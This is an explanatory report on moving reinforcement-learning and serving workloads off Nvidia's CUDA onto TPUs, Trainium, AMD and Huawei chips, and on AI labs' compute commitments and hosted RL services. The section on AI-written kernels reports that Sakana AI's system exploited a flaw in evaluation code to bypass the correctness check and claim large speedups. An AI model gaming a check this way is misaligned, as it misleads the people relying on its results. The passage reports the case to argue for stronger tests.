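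An attention head size that works well on Nvidia's GPUs can waste much of a TPU's capacity for matrix multiplication. Google's Ironwood TPU multiplies matrices on a 256-by-256 grid of arithmetic units. Many models use heads with 64 or 128 numbers per token, and the compiler fills the rest of the grid with zeros. This limits attention's matrix multiplications to 50% of the grid's peak rate at a head size of 128 and 25% at 64. Llama 3 8B uses 128 and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 64, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Nvidia's GPUs multiply smaller blocks, so they lose little at either size.

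This limit affects only attention, because the matrices in the rest of the model are larger. Attention takes up more of the computation as rollouts get longer, so the waste matters more in RL than in training on short text. A developer designing a new model can choose a head size that suits TPUs, but one starting RL from an existing base model would have to change its architecture and retrain it.

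Another problem is that XLA compiles code for particular matrix sizes, so a new size can trigger another compilation. RL runs into this constantly because rollouts rarely have the same length. In April, Basile and colleagues still listed it among the problems they were working on. One solution is to pad each rollout to one of a few fixed lengths. If those lengths were 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, a 17,000-token rollout would take up 32,768 positions, almost half of them padding. Packing several rollouts into one fixed-length sequence can waste less, but someone has to write and test the code that keeps them separate.

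In *TPU v6e Performance Deep Dive*, Gornshtein describes using the older PyTorch/XLA software to train a mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion parameters. The first run, on eight TPUs, reached 0.5% model FLOP utilisation (MFU). After a week of work, a second run reached 8.6%, or 17 times as much useful arithmetic. The first version would have passed a test of whether the model runs, but it would have been far too expensive for a long training run.

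Serving software needs the same kind of work. Google reports that between April and June 2026, its engineers made the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 about 3.1 times as fast on Ironwood for workloads that mostly generate text, and 4.7 times as fast for those that mostly read prompts. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the work took hundreds of engineering hours. One change rearranged the KV cache to reduce the padding in each block, which doubled the usable cache in the tested set-up and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 requests at once. Another allowed the amount of cache the chip fetches at a time to differ from the amount it processes, which made a very small model generate 49% more tokens a second.

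Other users of Qwen3.5 can reuse this work, but a developer with an unusual model may have to repeat some of it. Ibarra and colleagues expect a few weeks of tuning for a model whose dimensions suit TPUs. If the dimensions don't suit them, engineers would need to write new kernels before TPUs could match Nvidia's chips.

### How fast TPUs are after tuning

Google's best published training result for TorchTPU is 52% MFU with Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, according to *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. That is well above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining on Nvidia H800s. But Google measured the figure itself, it is the highest from the test, and small dense models are easier to run efficiently than large mixture-of-experts models.

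Google also reports nearly linear scaling up to 8,192 Ironwood chips, meaning each chip did almost as much work in the large group as in a small one. In the April tests, using 256 TPUs instead of 8, or 32 times as many, made training 31.7 times faster, from 0.68 to 21.54 batches a second. Those runs lasted only ten steps and used random data, so while they show that TorchTPU's communication between chips works well, they don't test whether a model learns properly over weeks.

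Ibarra and colleagues independently compared inference on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, using Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The comparison uses SemiAnalysis' cost estimates for a large company that buys the chips.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
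| Total tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |

At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its throughput per chip was only about 5% higher than either's, so most of the advantage came from its lower price. By these figures, a B200 costs about 1.4 times as much per hour as an Ironwood chip, and a B300 about 1.9 times as much. RL developers can often accept slow rollouts if total output is high, so this setting is closer to their needs than the faster one.

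However, the comparison leaves out some of Nvidia's advantages. Its GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't do natively, and Ibarra and colleagues say Nvidia still leads in that format. They also compared Ironwood with Nvidia GB300 racks that ran prefill and decoding on separate chips. The racks gave about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, while Ironwood was competitive at short and long ones.

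The requests also contained far less generated text than most RL rollouts. In September, Google still had to optimise the public software for speculative decoding, separating prefill from decoding, and moving KV caches out of the chip's memory. RL developers already use all three on Nvidia GPUs. vLLM's documentation for TorchTPU now includes separate prefill and decoding, so some of this work has reached users.

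### Running the whole RL loop on TPUs

Google has contributed a TPU backend to verl, the open-source RL framework, with a complete example that runs GRPO on math problems and puts the trainer and the generator on separate chips. 智东西 reports that verl's existing model and algorithm code stays the same. Google also added TPU support to Ray, which assigns work to machines, so one RL run can use CPUs, GPUs and TPUs.

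The example goes further than porting the two halves separately, because it also has to pass rollouts and weights between them, but it is still a starting point. Simpson's list of integrations that the TorchTPU team had validated includes vLLM, SGLang, TorchTitan (PyTorch's software for large training runs) and Ray, but not verl. The training and inference speeds that 智东西 reports also don't show how many useful rollouts TPUs produce per dollar. A coding agent would strain the system much more than these mathematical problems do.

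Developers could already run RL on TPUs without TorchTPU if they used JAX. Google's *GRL* (2025) describes how a team at the University of California, San Diego, trained language-model agents on games with Tunix, a JAX-based RL framework. Google Cloud's *Run reinforcement learning training on a TPU VM by using MaxText* gives instructions for a GRPO run on a single machine with eight TPUs. The developer converts a Hugging Face model to the format of MaxText, another JAX program, then converts the trained model back for serving. SkyRL, an RL framework with a JAX backend, can spread a run over several TPU machines.

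The chips therefore don't stop developers from doing RL on TPUs. A new project can avoid migration by starting in JAX. A team with years of PyTorch code would have to rewrite its own methods to move to JAX, and TorchTPU should save it that work.

### Amazon's TorchNeuron

Amazon released TorchNeuron as open source and opened it to all developers on 19 October, a day before Google released TorchTPU, as Bishop reported in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says this is Amazon's third version of PyTorch for its own chips since 2019. Like Google, Amazon decided to abandon PyTorch/XLA.

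Amazon says that existing PyTorch code needs only one configuration change and no rewriting to run on its AI chips (Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026)). According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, an unsupported operation runs on the CPU with a warning in eager mode, and makes compilation fail by default in compiled mode. The CPU fallback keeps the model working, but data has to leave the accelerator and come back, which can be very slow if it happens in every layer. A model can therefore work in eager mode during testing and fail when a developer compiles it to make it faster.

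According to its documentation, TorchNeuron can fuse operations in eager mode, but this is off by default. Fusion can slightly change numerical results, which could add to the mismatch between the generator and the trainer in RL. The 8-bit floating-point format requires Trainium 3, the newest chip. TorchNeuron supports the mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

Developers who need faster operations can write custom kernels in Amazon's Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI). Kernels used for training also need a backward version, which isn't needed for generation.

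AWS offers a vLLM plugin for serving and a version of TorchTitan for training, so a developer can do both on Trainium. An RL loop also has to connect the two. TorchNeuron is still in beta, so early users will probably have to find some of the problems with that connection themselves.

### AMD's shorter route

CUDA code needs fewer changes to run on AMD's chips than on chips that aren't GPUs, because AMD's chips are GPUs too. The ROCm version of PyTorch keeps "cuda" as the device name, so a script that uses only standard PyTorch may run without edits. AMD's HIP also has nearly the same commands as CUDA, so engineers can often convert their custom kernels instead of redesigning them.

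AMD's software also has more of a track record in RL than Amazon's new software. LMSYS reported a working RL loop with Miles on AMD GPUs, and the Allen Institute used millions of AMD GPU hours to generate training examples for Olmo 3. The Allen Institute's work involved only inference, but it shows that AMD's software can generate text on a very large scale.

Independent opinion on AMD's software is mixed. Ibarra and colleagues say that the vLLM and SGLang projects focus on Nvidia when a new model comes out, with "passable" support for AMD on the same day. They also criticise AMD for not yet routinely testing its software thoroughly before release. This matters for RL because faulty kernels are especially hard to diagnose there.

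The best test of whether RL is cheaper on AMD would run the same model and tasks on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, give each team similar time for tuning, and compare the cost of reaching the same score. That cost would include the engineers' time, which a comparison of tokens per second leaves out. A working RL loop on AMD or a good inference benchmark can't settle the question.

### Huawei and ports forced by short supply

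Chinese developers have a different reason to leave CUDA. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy, so a Huawei Ascend chip running below its full capacity may still be better than no chip. Huawei's CANN software can therefore be worth using even if it doesn't match CUDA.

DeepSeek is the most prominent example. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend for inference. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to serve models on Ascend. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

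Serving paying users on Huawei's chips is stronger evidence that DeepSeek's software works there than a demonstration would be, since they quickly notice errors and delays. DeepSeek's code should also help other companies port their generators. But the evidence covers only serving, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek can do all its RL on Huawei's chips.

T-Rex-V2's developers ran a complete RL loop on Ascend, though with only 64 chips, a quarter as many as Chen and colleagues used in two of their tests. Their run shows that neither the chip nor CANN lacks a basic capability that RL needs.

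Even perfect software wouldn't let every Chinese developer switch, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. A company that finishes porting its software may still have to wait for enough Ascend chips, or split its work between Ascend and the Nvidia chips it already has. Software that runs on both is useful in either case.

### Portable kernels and translation tools

PyTorch can keep most of a program independent of the chip, but custom kernels still have to suit the hardware. Several languages make these kernels easier to write, including Triton for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's Pallas for TPUs and Amazon's NKI for Trainium.

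A Triton kernel doesn't automatically carry over when a developer moves to a TPU. On GPUs, `torch.compile` normally uses the Inductor compiler, which generates Triton code. TorchTPU uses XLA instead. Basile and colleagues chose XLA because it has a long track record on TPUs and can schedule arithmetic and communication between chips to run at the same time. Amazon's compiler also bypasses Inductor.

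Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project, is meant to work on both kinds of chip. A programmer writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a loop over blocks (tiles) of a matrix, and Helion can turn this code into Triton for GPUs or Pallas for TPUs. In April, van Greunen and colleagues listed Helion support in TorchTPU as still to come, and by October TorchTPU included it.

Helion can save programmers from maintaining several versions of a kernel, but the best version for each chip may still differ. A tile that suits a GPU may fill only part of a TPU's 256-wide grid. Some algorithms also need their steps reordered. For Qwen3.5, Google's engineers rearranged a formula so that two parts of the TPU could run at once, which raised throughput by about 3% to 4%. A compiler might not find such a change without help.

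AMD's translation tool, HIPIFY, converts existing CUDA code by replacing Nvidia's commands with their HIP equivalents, such as `cudaMalloc` with `hipMalloc`. This works well for ordinary code, but less well when a programmer has used PTX assembly or assumed that threads run in groups of 32, as they do on Nvidia GPUs. AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64, so the converted program may compile and still give wrong answers.

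SCALE, from the company Spectral Compute, compiles CUDA source code directly for AMD GPUs. ZLUDA works on compiled programs, which makes the restrictions in Nvidia's licence relevant. These tools depend on GPUs being similar to one another. A TPU doesn't run thousands of small threads in the same way, so moving a complicated CUDA kernel to it usually means redesigning the kernel.

### Kernels written by AI

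AI could do much of this work because it can check the new program against the original. A coding agent can write a kernel, run both versions on the same inputs, compare their results and speed, and repeat this many times without human help. Google has released a preview of its TPU agent suite, which plugs into coding tools and helps developers port PyTorch models, diagnose errors and tune inference.

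AI systems were already producing useful kernels in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications on TPUs. This made an important Gemini training kernel 23% faster on average and cut total training time by about 1%. A large gain on a kernel benchmark may therefore make little difference to the whole training run.

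The checks on new kernels need as much care as the kernels themselves. KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Stanford researchers introduced in early 2025, counts a kernel as successful only if it matches PyTorch's output on random inputs and runs faster. The best models at the time beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since, so that result no longer indicates what they can do, but the two-part test is still sensible.

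A weak test can let faulty kernels pass. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some CUDA operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Other programmers then discovered that some of the kernels weren't doing the required work. The system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check, and Sakana AI acknowledged the mistake.

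Porting between different companies' chips also makes testing harder. Fuadi and colleagues found that Nvidia and AMD chips rarely produce identical results even when both are working correctly, so a test needs a tolerance loose enough to accept good kernels but tight enough to catch real errors. An RL team would also want to test the backward pass, a short training run and unusual sequence lengths, since a kernel can be right for a typical prompt and wrong for a 100,000-token rollout.

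If agents can pass such tests reliably, they should help small developers most. A company that can't afford a team of TPU or ROCm specialists might be able to pay for the computing time an agent needs. Large companies would save money too, but many can already hire specialists.

### Catching up with Nvidia

The savings from porting software to another chip can shrink as CUDA improves. AI agents can write better kernels for Nvidia's GPUs too, and Nvidia's engineers keep improving its libraries. In the earlier example of a rival with a 30% discount and a 20% efficiency loss, a customer saves 12.5% by switching. If Nvidia's software becomes 10% faster and the rival's doesn't change, the saving falls to less than 4%.

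New features often arrive on Nvidia's chips first. verl's documentation, for example, covers Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM serving software, its Nsight profiler and training in its 4-bit NVFP4 format. A developer who leaves CUDA has to give up these tools or find replacements. In September, Ibarra and colleagues predicted that vLLM and SGLang would support new models on TPUs from the day the models are released, once TorchTPU is stable enough.

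Rivals can sometimes improve faster because their public software is younger and has more obvious faults. Google, for example, achieved a threefold gain in three months, which Nvidia would struggle to match on a model its engineers had already tuned. But most of Google's gain came from work on one model, so it doesn't show how long it will take to make the next one fast.

Changes to PyTorch could reduce Nvidia's head start more broadly. Amazon is contributing code to the main PyTorch project to separate some functions from Nvidia's hardware, according to *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026). If the project accepts enough of these changes, new PyTorch features will be easier to run on any supported chip. Developers would still have to wait for fast kernels, and the delay would most affect RL teams that change their methods every few weeks.

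## Which chips AI companies are buying, and what smaller developers can choose

The cost of porting software grows more slowly than a company's chip orders, so the largest buyers have the most reason to consider alternatives to Nvidia, and many have. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, much of it on Google's TPUs, and OpenAI, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, plans to buy TPUs too. But both have also signed up for very large amounts of Nvidia capacity, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue has doubled in a year. Small developers can't spread porting costs over as many chips, so some pay a service to run RL for them and don't deal with the chips directly.

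### Anthropic's commitments

The most detailed account of one AI company's orders is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned stock market listing. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing included $161.2 billion of equipment leases through Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, and at least $114.5 billion for Google Cloud. Anthropic amended the filing a week later, raising the Google Cloud minimum to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

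| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | five-year leases | $32 billion | TPUs |
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | TPUs and others, split unknown |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | $33 billion | Nvidia GPUs |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Trainium and others, split unknown |
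| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | split unknown |

The averages assume even spending over each contract. Broadcom's total is a third larger than SpaceXAI's, but SpaceXAI's contracts are shorter, so the yearly amounts are about the same. Most of the leased TPUs are also not yet available. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes Broadcom as saying that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. That is about 12 times the GPU power of the Fairwater data centre that Microsoft built for OpenAI.

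News reports give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, starts at $542 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, includes chip leases and gets as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that Anthropic left the total blank in October and that readers can't add up its categories because they overlap. Sean gives $895.4 billion from the November amendment, so $800 billion is now out of date. At its third-quarter rate of $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, Anthropic would take almost 23 years to spend that much. Most of the large contracts run for ten years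 or less, so Anthropic must expect to use far more compute than it does now.

It is harder to say how much of this will go to TPUs. In *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026), Parekh estimates roughly $400 billion, about half of the October total. He counts all of the Google Cloud spending, although he notes that Anthropic doesn't say how much of it is for TPUs. He also counts another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing that Anthropic expects to buy for 2028 to 2031 but leaves out of its table of obligations. The Broadcom leases alone make up 18% of the November total, and adding all of the Google Cloud spending brings the share to 32%. If the expected purchases are added to both the TPU spending and the total, the TPU share would be 28% to 41%.

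Rijo estimates that Nvidia GPUs account for up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals, or 23% of the November total. So Anthropic may spend more on Nvidia capacity than on its Broadcom leases, even though it has the largest known commitment to TPUs of any AI company.

Anthropic says it runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, and manages the chips "as a single, fungible pool". Software it calls an orchestration layer assigns work to the chips. According to Forlini, Anthropic says this setup took years of significant investment to build and helps keep costs down. This is strong evidence that a company with enough engineers can avoid depending on CUDA. It is weaker evidence that a company can do so for RL, because Anthropic doesn't say which chips generate its rollouts or whether it ever splits one RL run between vendors.

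### OpenAI and Oracle turn to TPUs

The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relies on one unnamed source and gives no financial terms, but other evidence supports it. Parekh found that OpenAI had advertised for an engineer to lead the work of making its most advanced models run well on TPUs, for both training and inference. LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reports that OpenAI has half-confirmed the plan, but questions whether it will be profitable.

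In 2025, OpenAI rented some TPUs through Google Cloud, then signed a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Outsiders can't tell whether the rental helped it get better terms from Nvidia. OpenAI also uses or has ordered chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it is developing its own with Broadcom.

OpenAI's reported commitment to Nvidia is still roughly $600 billion through 2030, a figure Parekh attributes to Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang. Huang has an incentive to give a high figure, and it isn't clear how much of it OpenAI is legally bound to pay. Without a price for the TPU order, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is moving a large part of its work to TPUs or adding a small second source of chips.

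Oracle plans to offer both TPU 8t and TPU 8i on its cloud from 2027, which would make it the first major cloud company besides Google to do so. Developers who ported software to TPUs have had few places to rent them, so they swapped dependence on Nvidia for dependence on Google Cloud. A second large cloud would reduce that dependence, although Google would still control the chips' design and compiler. The Information expects the first users to be large customers that Google and Oracle share, so small developers may not benefit soon.

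### Nvidia's sales are still growing fast

On 17 November, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for its latest quarter. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz (2026) divides this revenue between two groups of buyers. The first is hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second includes neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI), AI laboratories and ordinary businesses.

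| Buyers | Same quarter a year earlier | Latest quarter | Growth over the year | Growth over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $35.1 billion | $60.1 billion | 71% | 23% |
| All others | $16.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% | 18% |
| Total | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% | 21% |

(The year-earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates.) The hyperscalers design their own AI chips, and over the year their spending on Nvidia grew much more slowly than everyone else's. This is consistent with their own chips taking over some of the work. Still, their spending grew by 71%, and in the latest quarter it grew faster than the other group's. Hyperscalers also rent many of their GPUs to customers, so part of this spending reflects customer demand.

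If OpenAI spread $600 billion evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2030, it would spend about $136 billion a year. That is nearly a third of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Losing part of that business to TPUs would hurt Nvidia, but the company could still sell more chips every year if total demand kept growing.

Google's chip business is much smaller than Nvidia's, though Google doesn't publish its size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth. All of Google Cloud, most of whose products aren't chips, brought in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, less than a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate of $138 billion in TPU sales for 2028, which is less than Nvidia's data-centre business brings in over four months at its current pace.

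Revenue overstates Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing, however. Google uses many TPUs itself, and those never appear as sales. Cheaper chips also count for less in revenue than in work done. Suppose Nvidia has 80% of revenue, close to the industry estimates that Koh cites, and its rivals charge 30% less for the same computing. Nvidia's share of the computing sold would then be

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20/0.70) ≈ 74%

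A shift toward cheaper chips could therefore be well under way before it showed up clearly in market shares.

### Other reasons to buy a rival's chips

A company may buy TPUs simply because it can't get enough GPUs. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has previously underestimated its needs. Anthropic (2026) announced its TPU deal with Google and Broadcom in April, after its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in a few months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also presents OpenAI's plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly.

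In a shortage, a chip can be worth buying even if it does less work per dollar than Nvidia's. Anthropic earned about $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that average rate, a chip that did 30% less work per dollar would still bring in about $1.20 for each dollar spent, before other costs. So a big TPU order shows that Anthropic's software works well enough on TPUs to be useful, but not that TPUs are cheaper than GPUs for the same job.

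Anthropic signed its large TPU deals months before Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so those deals can't show whether TorchTPU has made it easier to leave CUDA. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so companies that switch because of TorchTPU may not receive their chips until 2027 or 2028.

Chip sellers also give their customers credit. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt notes in place of rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left a billion dollars of rent unpaid for five years, it would grow to about $1.56 billion. This credit is expensive, but it lets a fast-growing company use chips now and pay for them later. Anthropic can't take it as cash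 to spend on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI separately identifies roughly $35 billion of debt raised to buy TPU systems for Anthropic, and Broadcom has promised to support much of it if Anthropic stops paying.

Nvidia does the same for its own customers. In August, it agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips, according to Parekh. Thompson (2026) argues in *Nvidia's Risky Business* that the company keeps finding new ways for its customers to raise money, and that this makes the whole build-out riskier. Some orders on both sides therefore reflect who offered credit as well as which chips the buyer preferred.

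These contracts can lock Anthropic in even if its software can run on other chips. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Until it reaches the minimum, using more of that capacity costs nothing extra, so even a much cheaper chip elsewhere wouldn't save it money. Microsoft's contract is a little looser, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

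The filings also include little information about RL. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third went to serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion, mostly for research and training. He also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs. Anthropic doesn't separate RL from pretraining and experiments, so RL could be anything from a small part of the $6.5 billion to most of it. The company also doesn't divide any of the three by type of chip.

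Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November, does not name all of its suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compares the prospectus with filings by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but the deal appears by name only in Akamai's filings.

### What a small developer can choose

A small team has little to gain from switching chips on its own. Suppose it needs 5,000 GPU hours of RL a year and rents Nvidia GPUs at $3 an hour, or $15,000 a year. If a rival's chip cut that bill by 12.5%, as in the earlier switching example, the team would save $1,875 a year, which is less than a week's pay for an engineer earning $150,000 a year. Switching makes sense only if someone else has already ported and tested everything the team needs.

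The team could still rent AMD GPUs or TPUs for a standard model that vLLM and its RL framework already support on those chips. For a new algorithm or an unusual model, it would probably have to do some of the porting itself, and a few days of debugging would cost about as much as it would save in a year by renting those chips.

Small teams may also find it harder to get Nvidia GPUs at a good price. Many rent from neoclouds, which often need outside help to pay for their chips. Tunguz reports that Nvidia has $32 billion of lease agreements directly with neoclouds and now intends to be more selective about supporting them. If neoclouds grow more slowly as a result, developers who rent by the hour will have fewer providers to choose from, while the largest AI companies have already reserved capacity years ahead.

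### Reinforcement learning as a hosted service

A hosted RL service lets developers avoid choosing a chip. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. The developer writes a training program in Python and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program sends commands to Tinker for the steps that require an accelerator.

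One step of RL takes three such commands. The program calls `sample`, and Tinker generates rollouts and returns the tokens with their probabilities. The developer's own code runs the environment, grades the results and calculates the advantages. The program then sends these back with `forward_backward`, which computes the gradients, and calls `optim_step` to update the weights. The developer doesn't specify a chip in any of these commands. Tinker divides the model among its accelerators, moves new weights from the trainer to the generator and handles hardware failures, while the developer controls the tasks, the grader and most of the algorithm.

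Tinker can serve small customers economically because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For example, a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 represents the update to that matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, 5,000 by 32 and 32 by 5,000, which together have 320,000 numbers, or 1.3% as many. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the large model, each with a separate adapter, and a team can train a model that would otherwise need several dedicated servers.

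A small adapter can store less than a full set of weights, but this may matter little in RL, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout. In its own experiments, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full training in RL, even with very small adapters. Those runs were much smaller than a leading lab's. LoRA also fell behind full training in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets.

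Hosted services could also reduce CUDA lock-in for small developers by pooling their demand. In the earlier example, a company that spent $1 million a year on chips couldn't justify a $500,000 port. A service with 100 such customers would spend $100 million a year, and the same port would save it $12.5 million a year, paying for itself in about two weeks. The service could then move every customer to the new chips without asking them to change any code. It might keep the savings, though, unless competition forced it to cut prices.

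Training services differ in how dependent they make customers. Tinker works with open models and lets customers download their adapters, so they can run the finished model elsewhere. Their training program still relies on Tinker's commands, but SkyRL, the open-source RL framework, offers a server that accepts the same commands on a developer's own hardware. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, launched for o4-mini in May 2025, makes customers more dependent. OpenAI keeps the weights, so customers who leave can take the tasks and graders they supplied but have to train another model from the start.

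Customers also lose access to the lower layers of the software. If the reward stays flat, they can check their own tasks and grader, but they can't inspect the service's kernels or change how it corrects the training–inference mismatch. If the service moves to a different chip, the probabilities it returns may shift slightly though the customer's code hasn't changed. A team can try mid-rollout weight updates or replay the generator's choice of experts only if the service supports it.

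Large users eventually have a financial reason to run their own RL systems instead of using a service. Suppose a service charges twice what the same GPU hours would cost to rent. For the team that needs 5,000 hours, the extra $15,000 would pay for about five weeks of an engineer's time, and setting up and maintaining an RL system could easily take longer. The service may not even cost more, because a team that keeps its rented GPUs busy only half the time pays double for each useful hour. But a company that needs 500,000 hours a year and can keep its GPUs busy would pay an extra $1.5 million, enough to employ ten engineers at that salary to run its own system.
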